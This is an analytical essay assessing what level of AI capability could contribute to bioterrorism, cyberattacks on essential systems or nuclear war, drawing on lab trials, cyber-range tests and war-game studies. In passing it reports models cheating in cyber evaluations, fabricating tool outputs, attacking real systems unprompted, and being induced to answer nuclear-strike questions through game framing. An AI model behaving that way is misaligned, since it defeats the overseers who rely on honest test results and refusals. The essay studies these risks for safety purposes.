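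Acquisition depends more on money, premises and suppliers' checks. Governments can tighten those checks regardless of what AI can do, and the United States has just imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* in November 2026. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by practising and seldom write down. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the example of knowing why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. Production and release add engineering problems that very few people have worked on. Olvera points out that biological weapons have historically come from teams with decades of experience and institutional backing.

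She argues that AI can't raise an attack's overall chance of success by much. If an attack requires seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI made two of those steps certain to work, the attack would still succeed only about 3% of the time.

That calculation assumes the attacker gets one try at each step. With three independent tries at every step, the same plan would succeed 39% of the time. Retries help only if the attacker doesn't repeat the same mistake or alert the police. They are therefore most useful in a private laboratory, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and materials and an adviser can help diagnose the failure.

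### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such an adviser helps. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and were taught only safety and, beforehand, how to use a language model.

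The main measure, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the true ratio of success with AI to success without it could plausibly be from about a quarter to 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

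Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some harm, but the estimated probability of a benefit was about 85%. There were also smaller signs of a benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

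Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that the models of mid-2025 had no large effect. That seems right for novices working alone. The trial was easier than a real attack because the participants had a working laboratory, received their materials and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other respects, because they couldn't study in the evenings, ask a friend or continue past the eighth week.

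In the group without AI, five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core sequence in two months using little more than search engines and videos. More than half of the group learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. A lack of hands-on skill is evidently a serious obstacle, but some novices overcome it without AI.

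Experts had not predicted this. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Their estimate for the internet group was nearly twice the actual rate. Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a biological catastrophe rely on the same sort of judgement, about events with far less of a record. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even with practical countermeasures in place. That figure combines biology with cyberattacks and other weapons, and counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so it is little help in estimating the risk of a pandemic that kills ten million.

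### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Advice from the models in the trial barely changed how many novices finished, although test results suggested the models could advise as well as a specialist. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities, according to METR (2026). On that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%, as TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025.

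People using a model do not get the full benefit of its ability. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the virology test with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used different models, so the true loss could be smaller than this gap. But a novice may not know what to ask, or may overrule a correct answer. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

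AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biological tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. One explanation for the difference is that people can't learn manual skills from text, in which case better models would hardly help novices in the laboratory.

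Another is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks. It looked at a task in which participants had to work out at a computer which pieces of DNA to use and how, then join them in the lab. Sixty people with AI requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate of the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

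If better advice had put all 60 on a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who picked the right plan were likely also the more careful workers. Even so, correct advice might have roughly doubled success at this task without improving anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

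Machines can also replace some of the hands-on skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on a set of tests that combine biology with software. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. Hands-on skill is therefore less of a fixed limit on what AI can add, but only for someone with access to such a robot.

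Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the figure of 1.42 describes AI that is more than a year old. The reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect a larger figure now, but how much larger is a guess. The DNA task was one of three that a participant had to complete, and the trial stopped well short of production and release.

### What the developers have decided

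In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating new models as "High" in biology, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards that year. According to Hindustan Times, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, which is a lower bar than showing that they would. The trial that summer tested models of the same generation, without classifiers, and found no large benefit to novices, so the precautions probably came before the danger they were meant to address.

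Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and in 2026 it placed its strongest models at the threshold for known ones. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a change to the definition of the novel-weapons threshold, so later judgements about whether a model has crossed it may not be comparable with the one from June.

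Anthropic has also changed its view of what skilled users can gain. In a September report on misuse, covered in The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, it said that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous research. It now applies tighter rules to newer models, across a wider range of biology.

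In one case from the same report, a scientist used Claude in May to prepare a grant application for work meant to make a virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic found signs that the work was meant for a military research body, but admits that it can't always tell weapons work from medicine. The case is weak evidence about intentions, but it shows that the people asking for help may have a laboratory, colleagues and a budget.

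None of these decisions concerns a catastrophe on the scale of ten million deaths. Anterola and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

### Whether modest uplift is enough

People who worry about small improvements argue that the harm is so large that even a slight increase in its probability is unacceptable. Sceptics reply, correctly, that finishing some laboratory tasks is a long way from killing ten million people. But help with the laboratory stage still raises the probability of an attack, because the chances of success at each stage multiply. If AI raises the chance of success in the laboratory by a factor of 1.4 and does nothing for production or release, it raises the chance of the whole attack by the same factor.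 Hard later stages make the attack unlikely with or without AI, but they don't change this ratio unless one of them is impossible.

The harm AI adds therefore depends on how likely the attack was to succeed without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year two trained groups attempt an attack that would kill ten million people, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and a hundred novices attempt it with a chance of one in ten million each. If AI multiplies every chance by 1.4, it adds 800 expected deaths a year from the trained groups and 40 from the novices. For the novices to add as much as the trained groups, AI would have to multiply their chances by nine, well above the upper end of the interval in the trial.

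So modest uplift could be enough for a group that was already close to succeeding, but a novice starting near zero needs AI's help at almost every stage. The trial gives little sign that small gains at each stage compound into a large one. Three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply the chance of completing the core sequence by almost three, while the pooled model's estimate was a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the stages are not independent, since somebody who struggles with one task tends to struggle with the next.

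The number of people who try could matter more than how well each of them does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that sooner or later one of them will use it to kill millions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him and the researcher David Manheim, who says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Would-be terrorists seldom have the expertise and resources, and AI that supplied the expertise would remove one of the reasons why so few people have both the motive and the ability. But AI would have to supply nearly all of the expertise, which is a much higher requirement than a factor of 1.4.

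People with some training fall between novices and specialists. Specialists already know most of what AI could tell them about their own field, so only a very good model can help them. Even a weak model can help novices a little, but it is hard to help them enough to succeed. Someone with a biology degree can ask precise questions and notice a bad answer, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such users may gain more than novices do. A small group of them would need AI advice mainly in the fields none of them had studied. People with some training are probably the group with whom the least AI ability would add the most harm. Evidence about them is also the scarcest, because the published laboratory trials have tested people without experience.

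A successful attempt in these trials produces a working biological product, which could in principle kill nobody, so severity has to be argued separately. To kill ten million people, an agent would almost certainly have to spread from person to person and keep spreading after health authorities responded. Against a known disease, the response can start from existing tests, treatments and perhaps vaccines. This makes most attacks with known agents far smaller, though a catastrophe is still possible, since natural pandemics have killed more than ten million people.

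### Novel threats and specialised design tools

A novel threat could evade those defences, so developers give it a higher threshold. Its makers would have no existing procedure to follow and couldn't tell from a computer whether it would behave as intended. They would need repeated experiments, with staff, equipment and time to learn from failures. A language model can suggest the next experiment but can't determine the result by reasoning alone.

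Specialised tools reduce how much of this a general model has to do. A *biological design tool* is an AI system trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and it proposes new ones. These tools can be fairly small. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe the usual division, in which chatbots "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices and biological models "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design more dangerous pathogens. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which genome models generated complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill bacteria.

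With such a tool, a general model needs only to choose the right program, run it and interpret the output. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested fifteen models on these skills using protein design software. Most could find information and identify a suitable tool, and some could run one. But the models were inconsistent at planning and at combining biological theory with the software, and many sometimes made up a tool's output instead of running the tool. On one task, human participants who already knew such tools scored 0.94, while those with only the minimum qualifications scored 0.72, so familiarity with the software can help considerably.

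General AI has improved fastest at running and repairing software. Righetti and colleagues warn that coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could help people modify biological tools or build harmful ones, and so get around the safeguards on existing tools. The general AI ability needed for a novel threat could then be closer to a competent programmer's than a research biologist's, provided that a skilled team does the rest. Even if general AI plateaued, the specialised tools could keep improving as biologists collected more data, so the general ability required could keep falling.

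### The requirement

A small, partly trained group working with a known threat probably needs the least capable AI. Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 and the errors that newer models have stopped making suggest that the best models of 2026 may already have the knowledge to advise such a group. Whether that adds an intolerable risk of ten million deaths depends on how close such groups were to causing them without AI, which nobody has measured. The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't show that AI has reached the level a lone novice would need.

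| | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Specialist advice that stays correct over months and catches the user's mistakes; a partly trained group needs it only in the fields its members lack | Research help at expert level; with specialised design tools, perhaps only the ability to operate and adapt them |
| Copies and access | One copy is enough, if safeguards are missing or the users can evade them | A few copies, with access to design tools and the team's experimental results |
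| Resources of the people | A laboratory, money, months of work and some training; a lone novice needs far better AI | A professional team with a well-equipped laboratory and probably years, most plausibly with a state behind it |
| Severity reached | Usually far below ten million deaths; a catastrophe if the agent spreads between people and the response fails | Ten million deaths or more if the agent spreads and evades existing defences; extinction would be much harder still |

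## Cyberattacks on essential systems

A cyberattack harms people only by stopping or misusing systems they rely on, so its severity depends on which systems fail, how many fail at once and how long they stay down. By contrast, a pathogen that spreads can kill millions of people with no further effort from whoever released it.

Helping with fraud and intrusion requires the least capable AI. It might write a convincing message to a victim or advise a criminal who is already inside a network, while a person makes the plan and takes over when the AI gets stuck. Attacking ordinary networks automatically requires an AI that can carry out a long operation alone, though the targets may be badly defended. Disrupting power, water or finance in many places at once, and for a long time, requires far more ability. Attackers would have to break into many well-protected organisations at about the same time,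 interfere with the machinery or records that the computers manage, and keep the operators from restoring service.

### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability, and Anterola and colleagues quote both. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with extra protection against intruders) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

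A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work against many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for entire attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

The High level corresponds roughly to automated attacks on ordinary networks. Critical requires much more skill at breaking into computers, but neither level requires that a model can cut off a region's electricity or keep it off. A model could reach Critical by breaking the security of browsers and operating systems without knowing how a water plant works.

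Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model crosses the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying this threshold requires estimating the harm with and without generative AI and deciding whether the difference is "severe". Stelling and colleagues criticise that word, among others, as unmeasurable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

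Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version of its policy described the danger but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still tests for cyber capabilities.

### A simulated attack on a company

The best public evidence on automated attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It built "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, or simulated network for practising attacks. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It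 completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

By May, a later version of the same model had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

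Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model improved. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. The finding that models can now finish all 32 steps is more reliable, and Anterola and colleagues say no model from before 2026 had done so. If the steps were equally hard, raising a model's success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its completion rate from 30% to 60%.

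AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The models were still improving when they reached the limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at only about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, neither of which finished the range.

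The range is much easier to attack than a real company's network in other ways. It has only about 20 computers, and the AI starts with access to the network. AISI left out active defenders and defensive tools, and it doesn't penalize the AI for actions that would set off alarms, so an attack that would alert a bank's security staff within minutes can succeed on the range. There is also nobody to switch the simulated industrial system to manual control. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

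Some test results may also overstate ability. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. It is building ranges with active defences, but none of the publications it had listed by late October included results from one.

### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 1 September, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

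OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra broke through the protections of a widely used browser in 29 hours. OpenAI's staff gave it a goal, source code, research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. The copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results matter for the minimum capability because no human expert guided the work. A group without one could, in principle, get the same results with unrestricted access to the model.

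Outside testers found a similar improvement. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, the skill an intruder most needs to stay inside a power company for months.

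The companies evidently mean different things by "hardened", since Astra defeated targets that OpenAI described that way. The designation seems justified as a reason for stronger safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about essential systems, because success against a browser and an operating system doesn't show that a model can disable a power grid. The designation's meaning may also soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that models are reaching its highest levels.

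OpenAI has limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and plans to extend access to people doing defensive work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the rules, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests. OpenAI also has other safeguards in case the model fails to refuse.

### From economic loss to ten million deaths

Cyberattacks can cause severe economic damage without AI. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage. He adds that significant attacks have cost tens of billions of dollars in some years, but that many years have none and the trend appears to be downward. AI could reverse that trend by making such attacks more common.

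Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cyberattacks, from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. That is equal to fifty NotPetyas a year, but the comparison is loose because the baseline includes the cost of responding to attacks and all spending on defence. A much narrower count, the losses people reported to the FBI in 2024, came to $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints, averaging about $19,000 each. Losses that small could become far more common without making ten million deaths more likely.

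The catastrophic cyber scenarios OpenAI lists are closer in scale to these economic figures than to mass death. There are three: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. Of these, only the loss of infrastructure would directly take away what people need to survive.

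Ten million deaths would be one percent of a population of a billion. A blackout of a few days in one country would kill far fewer people. To kill ten million, the failure would have to cover several large countries and last for weeks or months, until stored fuel, food and clean water ran out. Operators would have to be able neither to run their equipment by hand nor to replace it, governments would have to fail to ration and transport what was left, and countries that still had power would have to be unable or unwilling to help. A financial collapse could also cause deaths, mainly by interrupting the supply of food and medicine, but governments could distribute both without working banks.

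The attack would also have to succeed in many places at once. Suppose 20 regional operators must all fail, and the attackers have a 60% chance against each. That is the success rate on AISI's range, and it is probably much too high for a defended utility. If the outcomes are independent, all 20 fail in about one in 27,000 campaigns. If the attackers can try each operator three times without alerting anyone, the chance that all 20 fail rises to 27%. If all 20 rely on the same flawed software, one successful attack might be enough to bring them all down. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much equipment and software the operators share, which does not depend on the AI's capability.

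Keeping a system down is harder still. If operators take ten days to restore service and the attackers take *b* days to knock it out again, the system is down for 10/(10 + *b*) of the time. To keep it down four fifths of the time, the attackers have to succeed again within two and a half days of each repair, on average. Meanwhile, the defenders are learning how the attackers got in and can disconnect the machines that gave them access. Physical damage would slow repairs, but causing it takes knowledge of the particular plant, which skill with software doesn't provide.

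Few groups would have both the means and the motive. Criminals need victims who can pay. A state might want to disable an enemy's infrastructure, and Karnofsky notes that the United States reportedly planned such an attack at least once. A cyberattack is therefore most likely to lead to ten million deaths if it happens during a war, when fighting also stops repair crews and foreign aid, or if it starts one. AI agents have also attacked real systems without anyone asking them to, but that is more relevant to takeover.

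### Whether defenders keep up

Estimates of this risk also depend on what defenders do with the same ability. A software maker can use the same AI as an intruder to find flaws, and it has the source code and can fix them for everyone. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found. Defenders may also get the best models first. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time to prepare.

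The main reply is that finding flaws is becoming faster than repairing them. Karnofsky thinks a large enough supply of valuable flaws could overwhelm defenders and cause serious damage in the short term, even if defence wins in the end. Astra found and exploited flaws in hours, but someone still has to write and test each repair, and every owner of the software has to install it. Operators of power and water systems often can't stop their equipment to install repairs. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Astra was given this information in the test on which it scored 100%. If AI lets people find 100 serious flaws a month and a software maker can repair only 50, the backlog grows by 50 every month, whether attackers or defenders find them.

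This reply is convincing for the next few years but less so for a long plateau. If AI stopped improving, software makers could use the best available model to search existing programs and check new ones before release, until they had fixed most of the flaws it could find. Attackers would never get a better model to find the flaws it missed. The beginning of a plateau would be more dangerous, because open-weight models would catch up with the best model within months and repairs would take longer than that. Equipment that nobody maintains would stay exposed throughout.

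### The requirement

The best AI of 2026 is probably already good enough to help attackers cause severe economic damage, which here means at least $10 billion from one attack or campaign, if they get it without safeguards. People have caused that much damage without AI, so AI would add to the harm just by making such attacks more frequent or letting more groups carry them out. The public evidence doesn't show that any model can cause the simultaneous, lasting failures of essential systems that would kill ten million people. Even with a model that capable, killing that many people would probably also require a state's backing and a breakdown of emergency supply.

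| | Severe economic damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Automated intrusion into weakly defended networks, or discovery of serious flaws in widely used software | Entry into many hardened control systems at once, knowledge of the equipment they run, and the ability to stay hidden and undo repairs for weeks or months |
| Copies and access | Tens to thousands of copies, with safeguards missing or evaded | Probably thousands of coordinated copies, with lasting access to the networks of many operators |
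| Resources of the people | An organised criminal group or a modest state programme | A strong state programme that accepts retaliation, most plausibly in a war |
| Severity reached | $10 billion or more, usually with few deaths | Ten million deaths only if manual control, reserves, rationing and foreign aid also fail; extinction is very unlikely by this route alone |

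## War between states

Several states already have enough nuclear weapons to kill ten million people in a war, so AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale just by making their use more likely. Even a small increase would matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people is one in a thousand. If AI raises that chance by a tenth, it adds 10,000 expected deaths a year.

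AI used in a state's warning, advice or command systems could make war more likely by contributing to a mistaken or hurried decision. AI could also help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, making the rival fear that it could no longer retaliate. Or a state could attack because it expects a rival's future AI to give that rival a decisive strategic advantage. This last route doesn't require any dangerous AI to exist yet.

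### AI in warning, advice and command

Sotala points out that starting a world war requires control of a nuclear arsenal, not superhuman ability, and this applies to machines too. An AI with the authority to launch could start a war by misreading a sensor, and one without that authority could do so if officials believed its false warning and had no time to check it.

A machine needs little ability to create a risk of war, as a false alarm in 1983 shows. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite warning system, primitive by today's standards, mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles and reported that the United States had launched five. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had good reason to doubt the system and judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

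A better system would have given him less reason for doubt, which can increase the risk of a disastrous mistake. Suppose that real attacks come once in a thousand years on average, and that a warning system always detects them but also raises a false alarm every ten years. About 99% of its alarms are false. If officers believe one false alarm in a hundred, they make a disastrous mistake about once in a thousand years. If a better system raises a false alarm only once a century, about ten in eleven of its alarms are still false. But if officers believe half of those false alarms because of the system's good record, they make the mistake once in 200 years, five times as often as before. If they kept believing half, the system would have to raise a false alarm only once in 500 years to bring the risk back to its original level.

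According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises concern the final decision, and a leader who makes it personally may still rely on an assessment that an AI wrote. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI advice might do this. Officials could get used to relying on the AI and carry out its proposals with hardly any deliberation, until it was in effect making the decisions.

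States also have a reason to deliberately give machines more authority. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if it is backed by an automated system, because humans then have less control over whether it is carried out. A government that feared an attack on its leaders might find this attractive. This incentive doesn't depend on further progress in AI, so a plateau wouldn't remove it.

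### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can partly test how language models would behave as military advisers. Rivera and colleagues report that in 2023 the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for planning in a simulated conflict. They also cite earlier research by Emery, who found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

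In their own experiment, the researchers had eight copies of the same language model each run an invented country. Each copy chose among 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack, over 14 turns that each represented a day. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one without an attack, and ran each combination ten times.

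All five models escalated at first and built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7%. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Since the two versions presumably have much the same underlying ability, most of the difference between them probably comes from that training. If so, making an adviser more capable would not necessarily make it safer.

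Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Payne's games came two years later and used three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time.

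Over 21 games and 329 turns, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Neither side ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a test without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it was.

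Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In Payne's main account, Gemini chose it deliberately in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and the game's accident rule turned it into all-out war. Some of his footnotes instead describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices. The accident rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

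The game's scoring makes the 95% figure much less alarming. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave one leader a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Models that escalated were therefore partly doing what the rules rewarded, and the rules left out a great deal that real leaders stand to lose. The accidents are probably more relevant to real crises, because once a state is one step below all-out war, for whatever reason, a small error can be enough to start one.

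Jensen and colleagues tested models with single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios in which one of the nine nuclear-armed states had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Another 75 scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and to threaten their use 8% to 22% of the time.

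The number of decisions in each game could explain part of the gap between 2% and 95%. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The scoring, the deadlines and the way each side provoked the other could account for the rest of the gap. An adviser that rarely recommends nuclear use may therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis if leaders consult it every few hours.

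The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons 31% of the time when North Korea was the acting state and 10% when the United States was. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge.

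The wording of a scenario also affects how models respond. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, though the study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper's main finding was that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

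None of these experiments measures how often an official would consult such a model or follow its advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether diplomats would have threatened nuclear use more or less often. They do cite a war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But a defence ministry would write its own instructions, supply its own intelligence and perhaps retrain the model, and the experiments show that much smaller changes can alter the answers.

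This makes the results poor predictions of war, but it also means a government can't rely on a model's good behaviour in a published test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. More capable models might be more consistent. If AI stalled at its present level, governments would have to compensate for its unreliability with slower procedures and people willing to overrule it.

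### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own. Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a first strike is suicidal as long as both sides have this ability. One way to remove a rival's second-strike capability is to destroy its entire arsenal at once, which requires finding the submarines and mobile launchers that survive by staying hidden.

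In the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) used tracking and targeting as one of two examples of how AI might weaken deterrence. In their summary, quoted by OODA Loop, they judged that AI could reduce nuclear stability by 2040 even with only modest technical progress. For tracking and targeting, a state would need only AI that is good at finding faint signals in large amounts of data, not AI with broad abilities.

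Submarines are the harder targets. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for military cooperation, says navies search for them by simulating many paths a submarine might have taken, assigning each a probability, and updating the probabilities as signals come in. AI could help pick out those signals. But passive sonar, which only listens, can't reliably tell a submarine carrying nuclear missiles from one that isn't. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, is generally even worse at this. The oceans are also getting noisier.

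Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined the technologies that might expose them and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025) expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He argues that navies can use the same technologies to protect their own submarines, and that protection will very likely improve faster than the threat.

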